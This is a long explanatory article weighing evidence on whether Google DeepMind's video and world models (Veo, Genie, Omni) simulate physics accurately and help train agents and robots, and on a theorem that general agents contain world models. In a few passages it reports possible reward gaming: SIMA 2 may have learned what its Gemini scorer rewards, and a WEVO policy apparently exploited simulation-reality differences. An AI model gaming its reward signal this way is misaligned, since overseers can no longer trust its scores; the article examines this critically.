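The 78 percent for mazes counts a maze as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeded. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This reaches 78 percent when p is only about 14 percent. The average success rate for a single attempt would be higher if some mazes were much easier than others, but the published 78 percent is compatible with a model that fails on most attempts. On the mouse and cheese task, where the score counts every attempt, the model scored 17 percent.

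Giving a model ten attempts is a reasonable way to find out whether it can ever do something, but it is less useful for judging a simulator. An agent that practises in a generated world gets only one version of what happens after each action, with no one to pick the correct version out of ten.

For some tasks, the researchers reported results for both the best frame and the last frame of a video. Veo 3 tends to keep changing a scene after completing the task, so a correct answer may appear and then vanish. Someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which frame to trust. The researchers themselves decided what counted as success for the 62 tasks in the larger collection.

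The wording of the prompt had a large effect. In a test where the model had to complete a symmetrical pattern of random coloured squares, the success rate on a single attempt ranged from 4 to 68 percent across prompts. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, since a better prompt might always exist. That is fair as a statement about ability, but the scores also overstate how well the model would perform for somebody who hadn't searched for a good prompt.

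Another model may be responsible for some of these results. Google's service passes each prompt through a language model that rewrites it, and the researchers say this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the mazes, the symmetry test and the robot task, and it could not reliably solve them from the picture alone, so the video generator probably did contribute to those solutions.

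### Comparing generated video with real experiments

Wiedemer and colleagues left physics out of their seven measured tasks because other tests already covered it. Three of Wiedemer's co-authors, Kevin Swersky, Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos, had worked on one such test, Physics-IQ, which Motamed and colleagues published in January 2025. In their paper, Motamed and colleagues thanked Tim Brooks, who was then recruiting for his world-modelling team and wanted tests of physical accuracy.

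Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 physical events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They recorded two takes of each event from three angles, which produced 396 eight-second videos. A video model receives the first three seconds, or only the final frame of that segment, and has to generate the remaining five. They chose unusual events so that a model could not succeed just by repeating common footage.

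Three of the four measures compare where, when and how much movement occurs, and the fourth compares pixels. The simplest divides the area where both videos contain movement by the area where either does. If a real ball and a generated ball each cross 100 small squares of the picture and share 50 of them, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Two real recordings of the same event averaged only 0.68 on this measure. The overall score therefore sets the agreement between two real recordings at 100.

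A version of VideoPoet that received several frames scored 29.5, the highest of the eight models tested, while the version that received a single frame scored 20.3. Lumiere scored 23.0 with several frames and 19.0 with one, so seeing some of the motion helped both.

OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated video out of a pair, it was right 55.6 percent of the time for Sora and 86.9 percent for the multi-frame version of Lumiere, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy across the eight models, but eight models are too few to rule one out. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a failure of physics.

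Veo was absent because Veo 2 was not yet generally available. *Physics-IQ Verified*, a later audit by Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), doesn't fill the gap, since none of its six models came from Google. It does show that the original scores should be treated with caution. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. Some prompts described events that didn't happen. After the corrections, the agreement between the old and new rankings was only 0.46 on a scale where 1 means identical order, so roughly a quarter of all pairs of models changed places. Jaini and Geirhos also co-authored the audit.

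### How a video can look right and break physical law

A wooden block slides down a ramp. Viewers can't see how heavy the block is or how rough the surface is, so they will accept many different speeds as natural. Two blocks side by side reveal more. On ramps with the same slope θ and the same friction μ, each block accelerates at

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula contains no mass, so a heavy block and a light one released together should reach the bottom together.

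*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi et al., 2026) shows a generated video in which one block slides down convincingly, and another in which two blocks of different mass wrongly arrive at different times. Either block in the second video would look plausible alone, so a viewer can see the error only by comparing the two.

They built their benchmark on such comparisons. It contains 529 scenes covering eight kinds of motion, including falling, bouncing, rolling and swinging. A ratio between two motions stays the same whatever the camera distance or frame rate, which avoids the need to work out real distances from a generated picture. Where a law says that two quantities F₁ and F₂ must be equal, the score is

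S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

If one block takes 1 second and the other 1.5 seconds, the score is 1 − 0.5/2.5, or 0.8, even though a stopwatch would clearly show the mismatch. A score of 0.42 would mean that one quantity was almost four times the other.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested six video generators, including Veo 3.1 and Gemini Omni, and none scored above 0.42 overall, though all six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. The overall score averages different kinds of motion, and for projectiles and collisions it counts only whether the distances the objects travel are in the right order, so it doesn't mean that every video has a fourfold error. The researchers also discarded videos that didn't get the basic motion right, such as one where a dropped object didn't fall, so the score leaves out the crudest failures.

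The researchers used an image editor to remove the experimenter, suspension strings and release mechanisms from the opening frame because they wanted the models to respond to the physics and not the apparatus. This may make the test harsher, since the edit could also remove clues about what was going to happen.

*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) uses a more lenient method, which gives higher scores. AI models write questions about what a video should contain, then examine the video to answer them. Veo 3 scored 0.98 for having the right objects, 0.78 for actions and 0.68 for physics. Veo 3 and Sora 2 scored well above two models with publicly available weights. However, the automatic physics scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings. Thozhiyoor and colleagues asked four models that interpret images and video, two of them Gemini models, to spot violations of physical laws.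 The best was right 67 percent of the time, and most were close to guessing. These results are a reason to be cautious about using an AI model to judge a simulation or to correct one as it runs.

Some violations are more obvious. In one of Wiedemer and colleagues' tasks, a person had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. Veo 3 showed the person retrieving it with a tool in 11 of 12 videos, but the tool passed through the glass in all but one of them. In other failures, a falling glass landed unbroken and stood itself upright, and two colliding objects paused before an invisible force pushed them along. Motamed and colleagues describe a Runway video in which each frame is sharp and realistic but the sequence is impossible: someone lowers a burning match into water, a candle appears, and the match lights it.

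### Do convincing pictures show understanding?

A common objection is that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one. TechRadar made it in the headline of *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* after Genie 4 came out. Motamed and colleagues argue more technically that a network can make realistic video by reproducing common patterns from its training data. They saw Lumiere turn a red pool table green as soon as it began generating, presumably because most pool tables in its training videos were green.

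They also report an argument that a network that only watches has trouble separating causes from coincidences, because it can't try things out. It may learn that open umbrellas and rain appear together without learning that closing the umbrella won't stop the rain. Adding actions, as Genie does, partly addresses this, because the training data then includes what happened after somebody acted. It doesn't help with actions that nobody took in the recordings.

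Wang and colleagues argue that current world models sample from the visual patterns they have learned and don't solve equations of motion. That describes how the models work, but it doesn't settle how accurate they can become. A sampler that had learned the patterns perfectly would show both blocks arriving together every time. Their more practical complaint is that generated worlds rarely report their own state. Only 6 of the 163 systems they examined let a program ask for facts such as an object's position or mass, which a conventional simulator supplies as a matter of course. (Genie 2 and 3 are not in that count because Google never published full papers on them.)

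The usual reply is that researchers can measure prediction, and that it improves with more data and larger networks. Language models learned grammar by predicting text, and Motamed and colleagues expected video models to improve in a similar way. They cite an experiment with artificial data in which video models learned specific physical laws once the dataset was large enough. Veo 3 also did much better on mazes than Veo 2, which fits this view, though Google has not said how much of the gain came from scale.

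Thozhiyoor and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger networks were not more physically consistent. But their test included only two pairs of open models, one with 5 and 14 billion parameters and the other with 2 and 14 billion. That range is narrow, and the results show nothing about the effect of more data or about Google's models, whose sizes are secret.

Vinyals pointed out another difficulty with measuring what a model like Omni has learned from video. The model was also trained on text about gravity, so its correct answer to a question about falling objects may come from that text. He thought the purest test would be whether a model could derive something like the law of gravitation from enough video, without any words. He didn't know of anyone at the lab who had approached evaluation this way.

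On the evidence so far, the objection is stronger than the reply. Realism did not imply physical accuracy in the models tested in January 2025, or in Veo 3.1 and Omni when they were tested in September 2026. It is true that the models are improving at many visual tasks, but there is no comparable series of physics scores for successive versions of Veo and Omni. A steady rise in paired-object test scores across Veo 2, Veo 3, Veo 3.1 and each version of Omni would be good evidence for the reply. None of these benchmarks covers Genie, which could be more or less accurate than the video models.

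Some of Google's claims about its video models are better supported than others. "Intuitive physics" normally means people's rough sense of how objects behave, which can be wrong, as when they expect heavy things to fall faster. Veo 3's handling of vases and floating bottle caps suggests that it has some of that sense, but "deep understanding" is a generous description of a model that succeeded with falling objects half the time. In the Omni model card, Google makes the stronger claim that the model can "simulate real-world physics", though it acknowledges that complex motion remains a challenge. Google published no test results with the card at launch, and a top score of 0.42 in the paired-object tests doesn't support the claim.

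## Do agents and robots learn anything useful in generated worlds?

A simulator can get some of the physics wrong and still be useful. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone reaching for a cup, who expects it to have a certain weight and shapes their hand before touching it. The expectation is rough and rarely a mental picture, but it guides the movement. They therefore judge a world model by whether it measurably improves what an agent does, which realistic images alone can't show.

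A developer can use a generated world to test an existing agent, or to train one in the hope that it will do better in the real world. Google DeepMind's best evidence is on testing, from a large study that compared a Veo-based simulator with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. On training, the lab has a strong result from a model of a single video game and a preliminary one from Genie 3, but neither involved training a robot. Learned world models have helped improve real robots in at least six studies since July 2026, though the lab doesn't appear to have published such a result for Genie.

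### SIMA 2 learned to act in ordinary games

The first SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in a range of 3D games. Like a human player, it received only the picture on the screen and controlled the game with a keyboard and mouse. It couldn't talk, and it understood only the vocabulary in its training data.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) rebuilt the agent around Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini. The new agent can hold a conversation, reason in words before it acts, and work out what a user means by "the house colored like a ripe tomato". Most of its training data came from people playing games. In some sessions, one person watched and gave instructions while another played, so each instruction came before the actions it described. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.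 They did this in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, but not in Genie.

SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in these environments and came close to experienced human players. It also beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each of two games new to it, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. Without the extra training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded only 3.2 percent of the time on the automatic tests in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro only 7.0 percent.

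The low scores support the lab's view that a model doesn't learn to act well just from text, pictures and video. But SIMA 2 practiced on human recordings and conventional games, so its success isn't evidence that agents learn anything useful in generated worlds. The training also left SIMA 2 scoring about 15 percent lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test, 20 percent lower on a science test and 8 percent lower on a coding test. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, which seems to understate the drop in science.

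### How SIMA 2 trains itself

Recording people in every new game would be slow, so the SIMA Team also built a loop in which the agent learns from its own attempts. The loop uses two other Gemini models, one to set tasks and one to score the results.

In ASKA, for example, the task setter uses the current state of the game to propose a task the agent can probably do, such as putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 tries it, and the scoring model rates a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, taking into account whether the agent finished the task and whether it wasted actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team trains the agent on the scored attempts and runs the loop again with the improved version. The task setter can also use the scores to propose more tasks that need the skills on which the agent scores badly.

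The scoring model needs only the video and the instruction, so the loop suits Genie, which has no internal record of whether a fire is out or a door is open.

The team first tried the loop in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks. At first, SIMA 2 got a successful score on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it scored above 50 on every task, and its average was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours. However, the same Gemini-based model produced both the training scores and the final scores, so the agent may partly have learned what earns high scores from that model. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences, but only on a small set of examples.

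A second test in ASKA gives better evidence. After the agent had practised on tasks from the task setter, a person instructed it through the early stages of the game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game determines whether a player has a shelter, so this result doesn't depend on the scoring model.

### The Genie 3 experiment

SIMA 2 could navigate Genie 3's photorealistic worlds before training in any of them, though the SIMA Team showed this with examples and did not measure a success rate. The team then ran the self-improvement loop in urban worlds and tested the agent in natural ones. Most of the tasks involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store in an urban world or reaching a red mushroom in a natural one.

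The agent's scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in the natural worlds, where it had not practised. The SIMA Team calls the experiment the "first preliminary working example" of an agent learning inside a universal world model, and considers the gains in natural worlds initial evidence that such a process could produce increasingly general agents.

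Separating cities from nature was a good choice, because an agent that had only memorised streets would gain nothing in a forest. But the text of the paper doesn't include the number of worlds, tasks and attempts, or the average gain in the natural worlds, so it is hard to judge how much of the improvement could be due to chance. A 25-point gain can also leave an agent still failing, if it goes from 20 to 45, or starting to succeed, if it goes from 40 to 65, so it isn't the same as a gain of 25 percentage points in success.

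The gains in the natural worlds may also have less interesting explanations. The agent might have learned how far one key press moves it in Genie 3, or learned to walk straight to the target, which the scoring model rates higher. Both habits would help as much in a Genie forest as in a Genie city, but they might not help outside Genie. The team could have checked this by testing the improved agent back in ASKA or another conventional game, but it reports no such test. It also does not compare the result with the same amount of practice in an ordinary game, which would show whether Genie's variety made any difference.

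Genie 3's controls may explain why the tasks were so simple. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, a paper by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, also at the lab, says that Genie 3 accepts only camera actions and one general "interact" button. Those controls let an agent walk to a mushroom but not choose a tool from a menu, pick the mushroom and cook it. SIMA 2's other weaknesses, such as its short memory and difficulty with long tasks, would also be a problem in more demanding worlds.

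The experiment shows that the loop can run in Genie, since the worlds stayed coherent enough for Gemini to set tasks in them and score the attempts. But no published experiment has yet run the loop in Genie long enough to show whether the agent keeps improving.

### Dreamer 4 practised inside a model of one game

The lab has stronger evidence from a much narrower world model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. The previous Dreamer had also found diamonds, but it had practised in the game itself for 100 million steps. A robot usually can't practise that much, because it could damage itself or its surroundings while learning.

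Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of video of paid players and a record of their mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers first trained its network to predict what would happen next in the recordings, then trained the same network to imitate the players and predict rewards, such as the one for obtaining an iron pickaxe.

In the last stage, the agent practised inside the model by reinforcement learning, as the earlier Dreamers had. Each practice run began from a moment in a recording. A penalty kept the agent's behaviour fairly close to the human players', which also made it less likely to reach situations that the model simulated badly.

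The researchers tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 one-hour episodes that each began in a new random world with no equipment. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of the episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and found diamonds in 0.7 percent. An experienced human player needs about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

A rate of 0.7 percent means only about seven episodes, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.4 percent. The iron pickaxe is better evidence because Dreamer 4 made it about 290 times. An agent based on Gemma 3, one of Google's openly available models, learned to imitate the same players and made the pickaxe in only 11 percent of episodes. Dreamer 4 was also faster and more successful than a version of itself that had learned by imitation but had not practised inside the model, so the benefit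 didn't come from the recordings alone. The researchers did help Dreamer 4 by giving it a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks leading to the diamond.

| | SIMA 2 in Genie 3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | Varied photorealistic places | Minecraft |
| Controls | Camera actions and one "interact" button | Full mouse and keyboard |
| Agent | A separate Gemini model that watches the screen | Part of the same network as the world model |
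| Source of rewards | A Gemini model that scores videos | Events labelled in the recordings |
| Final test | Other Genie 3 worlds | The real game |

Dreamer 4's world model has 2 billion parameters and runs in real time on a single graphics processor. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap checked its accuracy by having a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 of them. In the best earlier Minecraft model they tested, the person completed 5, partly because that model tended to add large structures nobody had built.

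The researchers say that broad models such as Genie 3 have limited value for training agents because they still have trouble simulating the precise physics of handling objects and the rules of games. They add that such models often need many processors to run a single scene. This criticism comes from inside the lab and fits the results. Dreamer 4 learned to mine and craft because its model simulated mining and crafting well, while the published Genie experiment mostly involves walking to things.

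Another of their experiments is more encouraging for broad models. They trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours. By one measure of how accurately it predicted the results of actions, the model improved 85 percent as much as it did with all the actions, and by another it improved just as much. When they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model still achieved 76 to 80 percent of the improvement in two other regions, a lava-filled underworld and a land of black towers. If this also holds outside Minecraft, a lab could train a simulator mostly on ordinary internet video, plus a small amount of footage with recorded actions.

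### Testing robots in a Veo simulator

Testing a robot thoroughly is slow because someone has to set up and reset each scene, and some tests are too dangerous to run. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tried to do some of this testing in generated video.

The simulator is a version of Veo 2 trained further on a large collection of robot recordings. Given a picture of the scene and a sequence of planned robot positions, it generates video of what would happen. It produces four views at once because the robot, a two-armed tabletop machine called ALOHA 2, has four cameras. The robot's control policy receives the generated pictures and outputs its next movements, and the simulator generates the result. This loop repeats for eight seconds, and then a person judges whether the robot succeeded.

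The researchers ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy through 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the simulator and on real robots. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its success rates were correlated with the real ones but lower. A developer could therefore use the simulator to choose between two versions of a policy, but not to predict how often the better one will fail in actual use.

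To measure errors in the ranking, they used a score called mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, counting only pairs i, j that the simulator puts in the wrong order

Here n is the number of policies and Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i. Suppose three policies succeed 60, 50 and 20 percent of the time in reality, and the simulator gives them 30, 35 and 10 percent. It swaps the first two, whose real rates differ by 0.10, and places the third correctly. The score is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. A perfect ranking scores zero. Swapping two policies with similar real success rates adds little to the score, which is sensible because the choice between them hardly matters.

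Choromanski and colleagues also tested conditions absent from the policies' training. They used Google's image editor to put a coloured cloth on the table, add soft toys as distractions, or replace the object the robot had to pick up, then built the same scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The ranking error was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though a correlation based on so few kinds of change is not very precise. All the policies did so badly with the unfamiliar objects that it was hard to tell them apart.

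The videos also showed why the robot failed. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

The researchers looked for dangerous behaviour in the same way. In one generated scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The robot's gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved as the simulator predicted. This is a promising way to find hazards without hurting anyone. But the researchers report examples and no error rates, so it isn't clear how often the simulator would miss a danger or predict one that wouldn't occur.

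The simulator had the most trouble with contact, especially when the robot handled small objects. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was touching something else. The researchers expect more varied recordings of robots handling objects to help. They also want to simulate a minute or more and to replace the human judges with an AI model.

Errors like these do less harm in testing than in training. If the simulator makes every policy drop small objects too often, all the scores fall, but the best policy can still rank highest. Training, however, reinforces whatever behavior earns a reward. If objects sometimes appear in the gripper for no reason, a policy may learn to wait for them. The Veo study is therefore good evidence that generated video can help test robots, but only weak evidence that robots could learn from it.

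### Driving simulations and a robot playing checkers

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has taken Genie furthest toward practical use. In February 2026 it introduced the Waymo World Model, a version of Genie 3 trained further for driving (Waymo, 2026). The model generates camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements made with laser pulses. Engineers can control the simulated car's driving, the road layout and other traffic, or describe a change in words. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

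Simulated driving was already routine at Waymo, which says its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously and billions more in simulation. Genie adds situations the fleet has never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road and a truck facing the wrong way. The model can also replay a real drive with a different decision, for example to find out whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. Methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene fail when the new route differs too much from the recorded one, because they have no images of it.

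Waymo describes the model as a way to prepare its driving system for rare events and to create a tougher safety benchmark. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) also reports that the company uses it for training on unusual cases. Waymo's announcement contains no benchmark results or figures showing safer driving.

Simulations of the rarest events are the hardest to check. Waymo can compare a simulated left turn with thousands of real ones, but it has no recordings of its cars encountering an elephant. If the simulated elephant moves unrealistically, a car could pass the test and still react badly to a real one. Waymo could at least publish how well the model reproduces ordinary drives that were not in its training data.

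Google DeepMind's own robotics experiment with Genie 4 is at an earlier stage. In it, Gemini 4 Argon supplies the plan as captions. *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局* (喻, 2026) reports that the demonstration showed Apollo, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, playing checkers.

Hadsell and colleagues write that this "unlocks an infinite playground for robotics simulations", but they report no measurements and no trial with a real robot. The captions describe what should happen, and Genie fills in the movements. A real robot needs a policy that turns camera images into motor commands, and nothing in the lab's description suggests that it tested or trained one. The simulation may help people inspect a plan before a robot tries it. But to learn whether Apollo could pick up a piece, the lab would have to connect Apollo's policy to the simulation, as Choromanski and colleagues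 did with ALOHA 2 and Veo.

The "Future applications" section of the lab's Genie 4 page lists worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills. According to 喻, Diego Rivas said at the press briefing before the launch that Genie 4 was still at an early stage and that it wasn't yet clear what the full product would be.

### Do the gains reach real robots?

Several robotics groups have gone further than these demonstrations and measured how well real robots perform before and after practice in a learned world model. In *WoVR+* (2026), for example, researchers first trained a policy to copy 100 demonstrations of each of six tasks. They then recorded 120 attempts at each task on real robots and used the recordings to train a world model and a set of scoring models. The policy practised inside the world model with no further robot time. In 20 real attempts per task, total successes rose from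 47 out of 120 (39.2 percent) before practice to 67 (55.8 percent) after. Success rates improved on all six tasks, and chance is unlikely to explain the overall difference.

In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 percent. Success on a task with a cup rose from 33.3 to 83.3 percent, but a task with a toy duck had little room to improve because the policy already succeeded 95 percent of the time.

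Two other groups compared training with a world model to reinforcement learning on the real robot alone. In *WorldSample* (2026), the robot kept practising in reality while the world model helped it learn more from each attempt. In *WEVO* (2026), both methods started from the same real recordings, but the world model allowed another 480 practice attempts without the robot. The researchers also found a conventional simulator unreliable for the final stage of training. They suspect the policy exploited visual differences between the simulation and the real scene.

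*Physical Canvas* (2026) adds touch, which matters because a camera often can't show how firmly a hand is gripping something. The gains here were smaller. The weaker of two policies never succeeded with a test tube or a Rubik's Cube, before or after practice, as one would expect if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour that already works occasionally.

| Study (2026) | Real tasks | Compared with | Success without the world model | Success with it |
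|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WorldSample*, July | 5 | Learning on the real robot alone | 56% | 82% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined*, September | 4 | Copying demonstrations | 43.4% | 75.1% |
| *WoVR+*, October | 6 | Copying demonstrations | 39.2% | 55.8% |
| *Physical Canvas*, October, stronger policy | 4 | Copying demonstrations | 59.1% | 70.8% |
| *Physical Canvas*, October, weaker policy | 4 | Copying demonstrations | 11.2% | 19.1% |
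| *WEVO*, November | 3 | Learning on the real robot alone | 48% | 75% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the robots, tasks and starting policies differ. Each study is also small. With 20 attempts, a measured success rate of 75 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 50 to 90 percent. But the averages all improved, across different laboratories and methods. Together, these results are good evidence that practice in a learned world model can improve a real robot.

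Training with a poor world model can fail to improve a robot or even make it worse. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) trained the same starting policies with two different world models. Policies trained with the model that followed the robot's actions more faithfully improved on all four real-world tasks, and their final success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher than those of policies trained with the other model. With the less faithful model, performance at packing boxes and collecting pens either failed to improve or got worse. Each task had only 25 attempts, so a 12-point difference amounts to three attempts, but the larger differences are harder to dismiss. For developers, how faithfully a model responds to actions may matter more than how good its images look.

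In these studies, robots improved at particular tasks for which researchers already had demonstrations. The lab's claim for Genie is broader. Google DeepMind hopes that an unlimited variety of worlds will prepare an agent for places and tasks it has never encountered. To show this, researchers would have to train one robot on real data and in many generated kitchens, and another on the same real data alone. They would then compare the two in real kitchens that were not in the training data of either robot or the simulator.

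Even a very broad video model seems to need data from the particular robot. In *WorldSample*, a general pretrained model predicted the robot's behaviour poorly until the researchers adapted it with the robot's own recordings. Choromanski and colleagues had to adapt Veo in a similar way, and Waymo had to adapt Genie 3. UniSim's success on a real robot also came in a tabletop setting covered by its training data. Genie may therefore be most useful as a starting point for specialised simulators, though nobody appears to have published a comparison showing how much real robot data this saves.

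On 30 July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the lab's latest robot models, including one that can control an entire humanoid and another that can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The announcement did not mention Genie, Veo or practice in generated worlds. Companies often leave training methods out of announcements, so this is only weak evidence that the robotics team doesn't use generated worlds. Four names in the project's credits (Harris Chan, Shuang Li, Hanzi Mao and Kaustubh Sridhar) also appear among Genie 4's core contributors, so the two projects probably share at least some staff.

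## Does general intelligence require a world model?

The robot studies show that practice in a learned world model can help an agent, but not that an agent needs one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Google DeepMind, offers a proof that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

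In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can look and react without keeping an internal copy. Many later successes fit this view. "Model-free" agents learn directly which actions work, and some handle a wide range of tasks. Richens and colleagues asked whether this approach could lead to human-level AI without the hard work of learning how the world behaves.

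### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The next state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a:

P(s′ | s, a)

The formula in the first section used a history of observations, but here the current state is enough because the agent can see everything that matters. The probabilities never change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it never acts at random.

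Suppose a robot stands in front of a sticky drawer, and a pull on the handle opens it 30 percent of the time. Then P(open | closed, pull) is 0.3. The robot can always push the drawer shut and try again.

A simple goal is a state to reach or an action to take, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a goal can also let the agent choose between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. If a cleaning robot has to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, the depth is three. If it can clean the rooms in either order, it has two sequences to choose from, but the depth is still three.

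Richens and colleagues measure competence against the best possible agent:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

The failure rate, δ, is measured relative to the best possible agent. If that agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 has to achieve it at least 72 percent of the time. The theorem assumes the agent meets this standard for every goal up to some depth n, though the proof uses only a small selection of those goals.

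### How an agent's choices reveal its model

In the proof, the agent makes a series of bets. In the drawer example, the robot raises one arm and then pulls the drawer ten times. It succeeds if it raised its left arm and the drawer opens at most k times, or if it raised its right arm and the drawer opens more than k times. The arm it raises shows which result it is betting on.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
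|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right arm |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right arm |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right arm |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left arm |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left arm |

A perfect agent switches arms at k = 3. Someone who knows nothing about the drawer can watch for the switch and estimate the probability as 3/10, or 0.3. The exact match is partly luck, since the agent would switch at the same k for any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. The range narrows with more pulls.

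An imperfect agent may switch slightly early or late, but a larger error would lower its success rate too far. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the full set of probabilities, which is a world model, without any need to look inside the agent's network.

The theorem limits how far the estimate can be from the true probability p:

|estimate − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

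Each pull counts as two sub-goals, one for reaching the drawer and pulling it, and one for the result. The arm movement adds one more, so ten pulls make a goal of depth 21. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the limit is √[0.42 / (20 × 0.9)], or about 0.15. The table gives the limit for other cases, in percentage points.

| Pulls | Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
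| 10 | 21 | 14 | 15 | 20 | 46 |
| 100 | 201 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

The depth of the goals an agent can handle matters more here than how reliably it achieves them. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 2,001 must still have captured the drawer's behaviour to within 5 percentage points.

The limit is much looser, in relative terms, for rare events. If the drawer opened only 0.1 percent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 at depth 201 could be wrong by 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the true figure. So a fairly capable agent can know almost nothing about unusual events, the kind Waymo wants to simulate.

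Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests the result doesn't depend on the strict assumption, at least in a very small environment.

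### What the theorem leaves open

The model in the theorem can be entirely implicit. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the probabilities, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

The theorem also implies nothing about generating video, so a lab could accept the proof and never build anything like Genie. The drawer's entry in the model is the number 0.3, which doesn't describe what the drawer looks like. MuZero, which plans with compressed states, would fit the theorem's definition of a world model more naturally than Veo, which takes no actions.

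The requirement does not apply to agents that care only about the next state. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough model from such an agent's choices. For example, an agent trying to open a drawer should pull if pulling works more often than pushing. It would make the same choice whether pulling works 30 percent of the time and pushing 20 percent, or pulling 90 percent and pushing 1 percent, so it doesn't need to know the exact chances.

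The agent also faces new goals in an environment it already knows, whereas Google DeepMind hopes that generated worlds will prepare agents for unfamiliar places. In 2024, Richens and Everitt studied changes of environment and found that an agent able to adapt to enough of them must have learned a causal model. Adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals, so this result fits the lab's case for variety better. But it still describes only what the agent knows, which it could have learned outside generated worlds.

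The proof also assumes that the robot can always return to the drawer, which excludes irreversible actions such as breaking a cup or sending an email. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies irreversible actions as the cases where an agent most needs to predict consequences before it acts.

The conference poster for *General agents need world models* concludes that there is "No model-free path to AGI". This is reasonable if it means that a general agent must learn how its environment works. It is not an argument against model-free training, since an agent trained that way could learn a world model without anyone intending it. The paper also recommends designs with an explicit model, which goes beyond what it proves. The argument for those designs is a practical one, that they may be more efficient or easier to inspect.

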